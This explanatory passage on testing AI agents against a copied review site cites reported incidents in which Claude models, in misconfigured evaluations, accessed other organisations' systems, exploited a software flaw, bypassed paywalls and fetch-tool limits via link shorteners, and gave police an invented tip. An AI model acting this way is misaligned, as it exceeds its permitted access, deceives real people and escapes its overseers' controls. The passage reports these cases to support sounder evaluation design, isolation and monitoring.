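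A test environment that is supposed to be offline may still be connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that wrongly believes a review site is fake could similarly harm a real restaurant.

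These cases also show how easily an evaluator can miss an incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff discovered only while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

On 9 October the company disclosed further problems from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

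- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the agent gave the police an invented tip. Of these incidents, this one is the most like a fake review, because the agent gave false information to people who had asked the public for genuine reports.

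After these findings, Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It did so even though it described the real-world impact as minimal. The suspension makes the tests less realistic, but an agent's mistakes in them no longer put outsiders at risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic monitor the company has added, which looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

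An evaluator testing an agent on a copied review site should block every outside address by default and give the agent no working passwords, phone numbers or payment cards. The block has to stop a false vote before it reaches a real site, because deleting the vote later doesn't undo its effect. A unique phrase in the fictional restaurant's name would let the evaluator search the real web for anything that got past the block.
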